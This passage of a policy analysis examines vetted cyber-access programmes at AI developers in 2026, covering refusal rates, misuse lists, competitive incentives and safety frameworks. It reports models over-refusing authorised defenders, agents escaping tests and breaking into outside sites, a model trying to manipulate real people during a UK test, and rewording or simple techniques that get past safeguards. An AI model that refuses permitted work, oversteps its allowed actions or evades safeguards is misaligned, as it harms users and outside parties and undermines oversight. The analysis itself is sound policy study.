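Developers could deal with part of this by sharing identity verification. An independent body would check a person or firm once and issue a credential that several developers accepted. Anthropic already relies on outside bodies in a limited way when it accepts CREST accreditation. A shared credential would save honest users from repeating paperwork, and each developer could still set its own rules on models and permitted work. But a stolen credential might work with every developer, and one mistaken refusal could shut an honest researcher out of all of them.

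Sharing reports of misuse would do more against expelled users, but it matters a great deal which reports developers share. Suppose 10,000 people apply for vetted access and 100 of them are malicious. If the checks turn away 90 of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the others, the list of refusals has 585 names. About 85% of them (495) belong to honest people, so sharing the list would mostly spread mistakes. If OpenAI had shared its refusals, the researchers affected by its verification error in August could have lost access to Anthropic's models as well.

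A list limited to confirmed misuse would be shorter and more accurate, but it would still raise privacy problems. A report might reveal a researcher's identity, an employer's security work or a client's unpatched flaw. European data protection law gives people the right to see and correct information about themselves, and sets tighter limits on records of criminal offences. A developer might not want to tell a suspected attacker what it had noticed, but the person could hardly challenge a report without knowing what was in it.

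OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same security firms, so an agreement between them not to serve a particular customer could be an illegal boycott under competition law. Even without such an agreement, if they exchanged applicants' names, each company would learn who was considering its rival. A developer could also exaggerate a complaint about a customer who was about to leave.

An independent body could reduce these risks by holding the reports and telling developers only whether an applicant matched a confirmed report. Each developer would then make its own decision, and the applicant could appeal to the body. The body would need to store only the facts of the misuse and enough information to identify the person or firm, and to delete reports it could no longer support.

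This would work best against people who apply again under their own names. A state-backed group with a new stolen identity would not match anything on the list unless the body also compared payment details or devices. Collecting those would help it catch more attackers, but would also give one organisation a detailed record of how security researchers work across several AI developers and make it an attractive target for hackers.

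## What looser and tighter access have cost so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an approved user of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's programme attacking anyone, so a shared list of confirmed misusers might be almost empty. There is better evidence that safeguards block honest defenders, although the most detailed study tested models from 2024. On the benefits of access, developers mostly publish counts of flaws found, but maintainers have repaired only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

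### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from authorised defenders, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

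The rate varied widely by task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a machine more difficult to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Hardening is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work, so a developer would struggle to justify the result in the first row on safety grounds. The wording of a request seems to explain part of the pattern. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

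Telling the model that they had permission made students' requests more likely to be refused. Students who mentioned that they were on the defending team, or that the competition was authorised, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. When the researchers removed these statements and tried the same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7%. If they retried only the refused requests, some of that drop could be luck, since a model may answer a request it previously refused. The highest rate in the study was 50.0%, for requests with both an attack word and a claim of permission, but it deserves little weight because the other published rates imply that only about ten requests had both.

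The study is good evidence that models mistake defenders for attackers, but poor evidence of how often this happens now. It measured refusals by the models themselves, before developers added today's cyber classifiers. It also counted vague general advice as a refusal, so the models may have given a little help with some of the 291 requests. Complaints from security workers in the summer of 2026 suggest that the problem persisted, but they don't show how often it occurred.

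Attackers can also get past refusals by rewording their requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request, then complied when only its introduction changed. An honest user who asks plainly may therefore get less help than an attacker who experiments with the wording. The paper proposes judging a request by its content: how much it would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much it helps defence, how often legitimate users ask for it and how technically complex it is.

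Both papers support vetting in principle, because checking an account gives the developer information that it can't get from what the user writes in a request. But neither measures the harm a refusal causes. A student may lose a minute rephrasing a question, while Hugging Face may have lost up to three days. Campbell and colleagues worry most that unsupervised defensive agents might skip a blocked step and report the job as finished.

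### Attacks through ordinary accounts

Attackers use commercial models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 as the first large-scale cyber espionage carried out almost entirely by AI. Vetted access cannot have played a part in it, because OpenAI started its vetted programme in February 2026 and Anthropic started its own later.

The report also says that suspected Chinese state attackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026, but it does not identify the model in that passage. If the attackers ran an open-weight model, stricter rules at OpenAI or Anthropic would have made no difference. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and urges it to invest more in AI-driven attack and defence, so the company has an interest in presenting the threat as urgent.

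These cases show that ordinary safeguards do not stop every attacker, and Cisco Talos' account of state-sponsored groups that developers had banned supports this. The cases are much weaker evidence of how many attacks looser rules would add. Developers can report only the attackers they catch, so a rise in reported cases might mean more attacks or better detection. The reports also omit attackers whom a filter discouraged, because there was no incident to count.

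### A leaked model, and no known misuse by approved users

The clearest failure of restricted access came on the first day of Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later, the group reportedly still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for attacks.

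Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The case is stronger evidence about security than about harm. Even perfect checks on every Glasswing partner would not have prevented this leak, because the group came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Limiting access to a few customers leaves fewer accounts to steal, but the developer's staff and contractors are also a risk.

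The White House separately suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has published evidence that would let outsiders judge this, so it remains an allegation.

The lack of known attacks by approved users is only weakly reassuring. Daybreak Red began only in August and Anthropic's three tiers in October, and organisations can take months to discover a break-in. A victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used. The developer may know, but it has commercial and possibly legal reasons to keep quiet. An approved tester's attack on a stranger could also look like routine testing in the developer's records.

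How much we can infer from a lack of public misuse cases depends on how often misuse becomes public. Suppose a programme has 1,000 approved users and no public case of misuse. If every case became public, we could be about 95% confident that the true rate of misuse was below 0.3%, or three users. If only one case in ten became public, that upper limit would rise to about 3%, or 30 users. These numbers are invented, and no developer has published real ones.

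### Harm without a malicious user

Looser access can also cause harm when the user is honest. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes 122 test attempts that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in late July 2026, in which seven models were meant to attack simulated networks. In 10 of the attempts, the models took 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 targeted real software developers outside the test and tried to manipulate one of them.

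AISI, which had deliberately run both models without their developers' classifiers, described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". This is strong evidence that the risk exists, since AISI observed it directly and had no product to sell. It is weaker evidence of how often paying customers would see the behaviour, because four days of attack simulations are not typical use and some vetted customers still have part of the filtering.

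This and the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing make accidental attacks better documented than deliberate misuse by approved users. That may be partly because AISI and OpenAI examined their own test records closely, while nobody outside the developers can examine customers' records in the same way.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Supporters of wider access can point to the huge number of flaws that models have found, including the 129,000 that Glasswing partners reported. But software becomes safer only when someone repairs a flaw and users install the repair. The public record that Anthropic (2026) keeps of its open-source work shows how many findings get that far:

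| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without the firms' review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched by a maintainer | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That is a fairer measure than VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the larger number as the count of all distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities before review, so many may not be real flaws. VulnCheck's count of fixes is probably lower because Anthropic's public ledger withholds details until a flaw's disclosure period ends.

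Some of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about the flaw. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Other people had already reported some of the rest. Anthropic says many real flaws are still unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

The repair rate had been similar in the spring, at least for serious flaws. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said a patch for such a flaw took two weeks on average. That average probably leaves out the flaws still waiting for a patch, in which case the typical wait was longer.

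Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, and it had probably missed some fixes that maintainers made quietly. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the workload of maintainers who were already struggling, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By November, the 90 days had run out for anything reported before August, so the waiting period explained fewer of the unrepaired flaws.

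OpenAI's results show a similar gap, even though it paired its models with human experts. OpenAI says that by August its work on 41 open-source projects had turned up 858 possible issues and produced 263 patches, 143 of which maintainers had accepted. That is one accepted patch for every six possible issues. The repair rate may be higher, because not every issue needs its own patch.

Companies can patch their own code faster than open-source maintainers can act on outside reports. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from all of Anthropic's reports. The two counts may not cover equally serious flaws, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from having people ready to make repairs, and that defenders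 can get some of that benefit without vetted access.

Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. If maintainers fix 12% of reported flaws and half of all users install the fixes (an invented share), the average user is protected from 6% of the reported flaws, and an attacker may need only one of the rest. A count of flaws also can't show how many attacks the work prevented, because it doesn't identify which flaws attackers would have found.

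Anthropic acknowledged in October that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Three security groups, the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, said in a joint report that they expected attackers to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them, leaving organisations "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop. The number of flaws found is therefore closer to a measure of the work created for defenders than of the protection delivered. Finding flaws is still useful, since a flaw must be found before it can be patched, and Glasswing's partners fix much of their software out of public view.

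### What an unblocked model can do to a network

AISI's attack simulations give the best public indication of what a model could add for an attacker if nothing blocked it. The best-known is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the model has to take full control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover by a model, in April 2026. Others followed within months:

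| Model | When reported | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight model | July | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August | 7 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an earlier result of two for GPT-5.5, and chance could easily explain the difference between two and three. The gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain by chance.

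AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that the higher Mythos score came from a newer version of the same model. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A developer that vets customers for "Mythos Preview" may therefore be giving them a more dangerous model under the same name a month later.

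An attacker can make up for a model's unreliability by running it repeatedly. A full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85. If a similarly priced model had a 3 in 10 chance of success on each attempt, an attacker could make ten independent attempts for about $850 and would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

That calculation applies better to the simulation than to a real company. The Last Ones has no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. In a real attack, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then block the next nine. The results are strong evidence that models can take over small, poorly defended networks by themselves, but weak evidence about well-defended ones.

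Another uncertainty is that the rule-breaking AISI found in its cyber tests could make models look more skilled than they are, as The Decoder points out. But attackers can also take unintended routes, so a shortcut overstates the danger only if it depends on something that exists in the test and not in a real network.

Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, a better-defended network, which partly answers the objection that AISI's earlier networks were too easy. AISI published that result on 1 December, only eight months after the first takeover of The Last Ones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The NCSC addressed its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), to all organisations, including those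 that never use AI.

AISI had switched off both models' cyber safeguards, so the result is closer to what a thief might get from a stolen account with few restrictions than to what an ordinary subscriber gets. How much a stolen account adds depends on what the thief could download instead. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also compared how often models could exploit known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to run arbitrary code. The most capable models managed this for 20 of 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

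At that time, an unblocked closed model would have helped an attacker far more than the free model Kimi K3, especially with writing exploits. The difference mattered less against a small company with weak defences, because Kimi K3 could sometimes take over such a network too. Blocks on closed models therefore protect well-defended targets most. They protect small companies less as open-weight models improve, and small companies are also likely to be slower to install patches.

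### Figures that nobody can yet compare

For each access tier, none of the three developers appears to publish how many applicants it approves, how many legitimate requests it blocks or how many approved users misuse its models. In August, for example, the main page for OpenAI's Daybreak had figures for flaws, patches and spending, but not for approvals, blocked requests or misuse. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access strikes a better balance between blocking legitimate work and allowing misuse.

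The existing figures use different units. Anthropic has reported the share of sessions in which its filters intervene, OpenAI the share of difficult requests that its models complete, and Campbell and colleagues the share of student conversations that ended in a refusal. If a programmer makes 50 requests in one session and a filter blocks one, the block rate is 2% by request but 100% by session.

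Giving every tier the same requests and having security professionals judge the answers would settle part of this. The requests would need to include routine work as well as difficult cases, because testing only exploit writing would show little about how the tiers serve malware analysts or programmers fixing bugs.

Misuse is harder to compare. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 approved users, and one reports five cases of misuse while the other reports one. The second may have better vetting, or it may be worse at noticing misuse. With the developers' agreement, an outside body could test this by submitting applications under false identities and running simulated misuse from approved accounts. It would then record how many of these applications each developer accepted and how long each took to notice the simulated misuse.

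## What pushes a developer to loosen or tighten access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept changing their access rules in 2026, but none of them published the figures that would show whether a change was justified. The events just before each change give some idea of the reasons. Much of the loosening followed complaints from security workers. Anthropic tightened access after a government order, and OpenAI did so after tests showed that a model had become more dangerous.

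| Change in 2026 | Who could enter | What they got or lost | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 February:** OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals who passed an identity check, and invited teams | Fewer blocks on GPT-5.3-Codex | A model that might be "High" for cyber capability |
| **7 April:** Anthropic starts Project Glasswing | About 50 chosen organisations | Mythos Preview | A jump in capability, without safeguards good enough for public release |
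| **14 April:** OpenAI expands its programme | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Fewer blocks, and GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers | Partners' complaints about refusals; Glasswing, a week earlier |
| **2 June:** Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview | Criticism of the selection; two months of lobbying |
| **12 June:** Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody | Lost both models | Amazon's report of a bypass; a government order |
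| **10 August:** OpenAI opens Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Complaints that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too often |
| **1 September:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Searches for vulnerabilities in source code | Complaints about price, data retention and safeguards |
| **2 September:** Google opens the Fairwind Program | Organisations that passed background checks | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Both rivals' programmes |
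| **6 October:** Anthropic opens three tiers | Organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier | Mythos 5.1 | The open-weight GLM-5.3; Anthropic's own promise in June |
| **By 30 November:** OpenAI narrows Daybreak | Individuals, for Blue only | Ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 models for Blue users | Astra's "Critical" rating; the break-in at Hugging Face |

The last column lists what came before each change, which is not always what caused it. In the table, only the release of Fable 5.1 gave more access to people who had no approval. Every other loosening was for users the developer had vetted or chosen, so the companies have competed mainly over customers whose identity they know.

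### Pressure to loosen

No developer appears to have published how many security customers it lost because of refusals. The public evidence is mostly complaints, and developers have acted on them. OpenAI designed GPT-5.4-Cyber to reduce "unnecessary friction" after some partners said earlier models had refused dual-use work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber after similar complaints in the summer.

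Complaints about wrongful blocks may have more influence than they should, because hardly anyone complains about a filter that is too loose. A customer who is wrongly blocked notices at once and can cancel their subscription. People protected by a filter never find out that it stopped an attack on them, and victims of an attack it missed usually can't tell which model the attacker used.

Security vendors matter out of proportion to their number, because each brings its own customers. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In August the vendor ArmorCode, whose platform handles more than 300 billion security findings a year, publicised its acceptance into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company's chief product officer, Mark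 Lambert, told customers they would get a more accurate picture of their risks. At the time, the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, which any customer could buy, so ArmorCode was advertising its permission more than the model.

A vendor that builds its product around one model has to retest it before switching to another, so the developer that admits the vendor first may keep that vendor's business for a long time. This gives developers a reason to loosen access early for large vendors, and much less reason to do so for a lone researcher. The difficulty of switching may also make vendors reluctant to criticise a developer that can withdraw their approval.

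Vetted access also lets a developer earn money from models it would otherwise have to withhold. Axios noted that this was useful to OpenAI and Anthropic as they considered listing their shares. *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was planning a product to help customers automate security work with its new cyber model. The product would also let OpenAI see more of what customers did with the model, so in this case selling more could make monitoring easier.

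In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, such as water and electricity companies, and aimed for them to use it within six months. That is ten times the usage credits Anthropic committed to Glasswing in April. The subsidy should help organisations that could not have afforded access, and it introduces them to OpenAI's tools before a rival's.

Open-weight models weaken the case for blocks and give blocked customers an alternative. In its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI predicted that advanced cyber models would almost certainly become available worldwide, and argued for equipping defenders before attackers caught up. The spread was faster than some practitioners expected. In April, Edward Wu, who runs the security start-up Dropzone AI, expected attackers to get Mythos-like capabilities over the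 next 12 to 18 months (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy*). GLM-5.3 came out about four months later. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to stay strict, they would lose some customers to open-weight models like GLM-5.3.

### Pressure to tighten

The June order on Fable 5 is the clearest case of outside pressure, since Anthropic replaced its filter only after the government had forced the model off the market. The government can still reimpose the controls. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after receiving only a request.

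But officials also push the other way. In June, for example, David Sacks complained that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, and a month later he complained that American models were too restricted. A developer that wants to please the government therefore has a strong reason to block whatever officials have just noticed, and a weaker reason to reduce risks they haven't noticed.

Courts may become another source of pressure. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit concerns agents that OpenAI itself was testing, so even a complete win for California would not establish that a developer is liable for what a vetted customer does. It would, however, make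 carelessness with unblocked models more expensive.

Developers cannot easily predict how a court would treat misuse by a vetted customer. A judge might see the vetting as reasonable care, or as proof that the developer knew it was handing over something dangerous. Liability is also likely to be one-sided. A hospital might sue a developer whose model helped an attacker, but it would have little hope of suing over a model's refusal to help its security team.

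Reputation is a weaker and less consistent influence. Forlini notes that OpenAI and other developers were criticized in September after their agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside websites. Criticism like this is awkward for a company that sells security products, since customers may ask how well it protects its own systems. But overcautious filters also hurt a developer's reputation, and security researchers were joking about Fable 5's filters the day it launched.

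Rising capability seems to be the main reason OpenAI has tightened access. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had highlighted the growing risks: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said the model therefore needed stronger safeguards.

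OpenAI had partly committed itself in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI wrote this rule in April 2025, before it had such a model or customers waiting for one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for about two weeks in August 2026. Concern about Astra's capability therefore delayed the model, but it still went on sale in early September.

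Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a model needs, so chips that could have handled 120 tasks handle only 100. OpenAI had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do. A rival that skips the monitoring can charge less or serve more customers, and that advantage grows as models need closer monitoring.

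### What timing can show about rivalry

OpenAI started its programme of vetted access in February, although its announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber looks like a reply to Anthropic, which had announced Mythos Preview a week earlier. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* shows that OpenAI was already planning such programmes when it announced its Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of security practitioners. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, dates that announcement to 10 December 2025, almost four months before Glasswing.

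Glasswing cannot have caused OpenAI's programme, which began in February, because Anthropic didn't launch Glasswing until April. But it may have led OpenAI to announce the programme's April expansion sooner, admit more people or present it differently. A week would be very little time to train and test a new model, but OpenAI may have had longer to react, because Anthropic had accidentally published a draft about Mythos in March.

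Two launches can also fall close together by chance. Suppose a company makes one access announcement a month, on random dates. There is about a 21% chance that at least one falls in the week after a given announcement by its rival. If the rival makes ten announcements in a year, about two of them will seem to get a response within a week, even if neither company is reacting to the other.

OpenAI's statements are better evidence of rivalry than the date. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters at the April launch that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. In its action plan that month, OpenAI criticised limiting models to "a very small number of approved partners", which would have made most readers think of Glasswing. These statements suggest that OpenAI used wide access to set itself apart from Anthropic, but it might have admitted just as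 many people without Glasswing.

The two companies may simply have judged the risk differently. Jonny Scott of the UK firm Phoenix Software told Williams that they had "very different risk tolerances". If so, each would have chosen roughly the policy it did even without watching the other.

OpenAI's decisions in the autumn are hard to explain by rivalry alone. Anthropic opened a Mythos model to individuals on 6 October, which should have pushed OpenAI to do something similar. OpenAI did announce early access to Astra for more individual researchers on 5 November, but by the end of that month it had narrowed what individuals could get. It had written in April that vetting should become stricter as models became more powerful or permissive, and it seems to have followed that principle even while a competitor was widening access.

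Rivalry can also tighten access. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, reported the bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5.

Internal documents showing what staff discussed before a decision would be much better evidence than dates. Outsiders would also have a stronger reason to suspect a race if a developer loosened a rule soon after a rival did, without a new model, a better filter or new findings about risk. None of the changes in the table fits that description.

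### An illustration with two developers

A small model shows when competition would lead developers to loosen and whether the public would suffer. All the numbers are invented.

Two developers each earn 100 from security users. If only one of them loosens its policy, it takes 30 from the other. Each loose policy also causes misuse harm of 40, and the developer bears a share *f* of that harm through lawsuits, lost business or government penalties. The rest falls on other people. One developer's result then depends on both choices:

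| | The rival stays tight | The rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay tight** | 100 | 70 |
| **Loosen** | 130 − 40*f* | 100 − 40*f* |

If the rival stays tight, loosening adds 30 to a developer's payoff and subtracts 40*f*. If the rival loosens, loosening too prevents a loss of 30 and again subtracts 40*f*. Loosening therefore leaves the developer better off, whatever the rival does, if 40*f* is less than 30, or *f* is below 0.75.

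In practice, *f* could be far lower. If victims traced an attack to the right model one time in ten, and the developer then paid half the damage, *f* would be 0.05. Both developers would then loosen access. Neither would end up with more customers, because each would win back those it lost to the other, and their policies would cause a total harm of 80. Each developer would also be slightly worse off, with 98 instead of 100. This is the usual argument that competition damages safety.

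Now suppose that each loose policy also benefits other people by 50, because defenders find and repair flaws in widely used software. The developers receive none of this benefit, so both still loosen. Their policies now bring total benefits of 100 and harm of 80, so the same race leaves society better off by 20.

The dispute over access is largely about whether the benefit of a looser policy outweighs the harm. When OpenAI argued in April for admitting thousands of defenders, it was betting that the benefit was larger. Anthropic was betting that a model as strong as Mythos Preview would do more harm than good outside a small group, at least until it had better safeguards. Someone can agree that competition drives developers to loosen access and still think the result is good.

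Making developers pay for more of the harm does not always improve the outcome either. If a court raised *f* to 0.9, both developers would keep access tight. That would prevent a loss of 80 if loose access protected nobody, but it would forgo a gain of 20 if loose access gave others protection worth 50.

Vetting users is a more useful change. Suppose each developer loosens its policy only for users it has checked carefully. The harm from each policy falls from 40 to 4, while the protection falls only from 50 to 40, because some honest defenders fail the checks or don't apply. A developer that loosens alone now takes 25 from its rival. Since 25 is always greater than 4*f*, loosening benefits the developer at any value of *f*, and it also helps the public.

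But the developers can then compete by making the checks easier. Suppose laxer checks win another 10 from the rival, raise the harm from 4 to 20 and raise the protection only from 40 to 42. Relaxing the checks pays whenever *f* is below 0.625, because the extra harm is 16. If both developers do it, neither gains customers:

| Policy, if both developers adopt it | Harm from each | Protection from each | Total protection minus total harm |
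|---|---|---|---|
| Loose for everyone, protecting nobody | 40 | 0 | −80 |
| Loose for everyone, protecting others | 40 | 50 | +20 |
| Loose for users who pass careful checks | 4 | 40 | +72 |
| Loose for users who pass lax checks | 20 | 42 | +44 |

Lax checks still leave society better off than if both developers had kept access tight, but 28 worse off than careful checks would. Customers can easily compare forms and waiting times, but outsiders have no published figures on how many malicious applicants each developer catches, so a race to relax the checks would be hard to see.

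The model also has each developer choose only once, whereas real developers can respond to each other. Suppose the amounts in the first example are monthly and *f* is 0.25. A developer that loosens alone gains 20 in the first month. If its rival follows after that month, both then earn 10 a month less than if they had stayed tight, so the first developer's early gain is gone by the end of the third month. If the rival follows within a week, the first developer gains only about 7 from new customers and loses 10 from the harm in the same month, so it has no reason to loosen. Quick imitation can therefore discourage a race, though people often take it as a sign of one. It discourages a race less if customers stay with whoever loosened first, which is likely because changing vendor is difficult.

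### What the safety frameworks allow when a rival loosens

All three developers have published safety frameworks, in which they commit to safeguards for dangerous models. Each framework includes some provision for what other developers do.

OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still linked to the 2025 version when it rated Astra on 1 September. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

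- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi read the main change as permission to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an appendix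 called "Commitments Related to Competitors". This version also separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some measures for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did.

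The main case for such provisions is the marginal-risk argument Anthropic used to defend Fable 5, which is that a safeguard may protect nobody if only one company keeps it. A written clause also has an advantage over quiet changes, because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause.

In the two-developer model, such a clause might help both sides keep access tight. A developer that promises restraint whatever happens can end up with 70 while its rival earns more than 100. Making the promise conditional on the rival's restraint reduces what the rival can gain by loosening. This works only if the rival cares about the response, and a company that gives its model away has little reason to.

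OpenAI's condition about staying more protective limits loosening when two developers both follow it. The one with stronger safeguards may loosen them nearly to the other's level, but the other can't then cite that as a reason to go lower. The condition limits little once a third developer has almost no safeguards, because nearly any filter is more protective. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at least 64% of the time, so a closed developer could loosen a great deal and still be stricter than Z.ai.

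The condition about severe harm is then the main limit on loosening access, and OpenAI sets a high threshold for it. A severe harm must kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has estimated that cybercrime worldwide might cost around $500 billion a year. A looser policy that added 5% to that total would cause $25 billion of damage, mostly to ordinary businesses and their customers, and still fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

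Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. One weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and would do so while under pressure from a competitor. Rivals can also affect its safeguards without a formal adjustment, because OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. The three conditions for a formal adjustment do not apply to that judgement.

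OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause for any change in the table. Developers can let rivals influence access without invoking such a clause. Anthropic, for example, tied Fable 5's limit on finding vulnerabilities to what other widely available models could easily find.

### Proposals to change the incentives

A common minimum standard would stop a developer from winning customers by dropping a safeguard that its rivals keep. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a single US framework based on existing state safety laws, with a stronger role for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. On 21 October, OpenAI went further in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calling for governments to require AI developers, companies that host or build on models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also called for developers to act together, alongside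 government measures that change their incentives.

Government involvement matters partly because competing companies could break competition law if they agreed among themselves on what not to sell. It also makes the rules harder to abandon when a competitor does well. But OpenAI has an interest in what the rules require, because a company that already pays for identity checks and heavy monitoring would find strict rules easier to meet than a small new rival would.

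A standard's scope matters as much as its strictness. In the model, a ban on all loose access prevents a loss of 80 if loose access protects nobody, but gives up a gain of 20 if loose access protects others. Legislators would therefore have to settle whether loose access does more good than harm before they wrote the ban. A standard for the quality of vetting avoids most of that problem, because careful checks did better than lax ones in the example. It could require every developer to catch a certain share of false applications and to detect simulated misuse within a set time. Developers could still compete on price, skill and speed of approval.

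A minimum standard would not stop developers from restricting access too much. Regulators could address this by requiring developers to publish how much legitimate work each tier blocks, measured on the same requests. Rules that also covered hosting companies would reach some users of open-weight models, but not those who run a model on their own machines.

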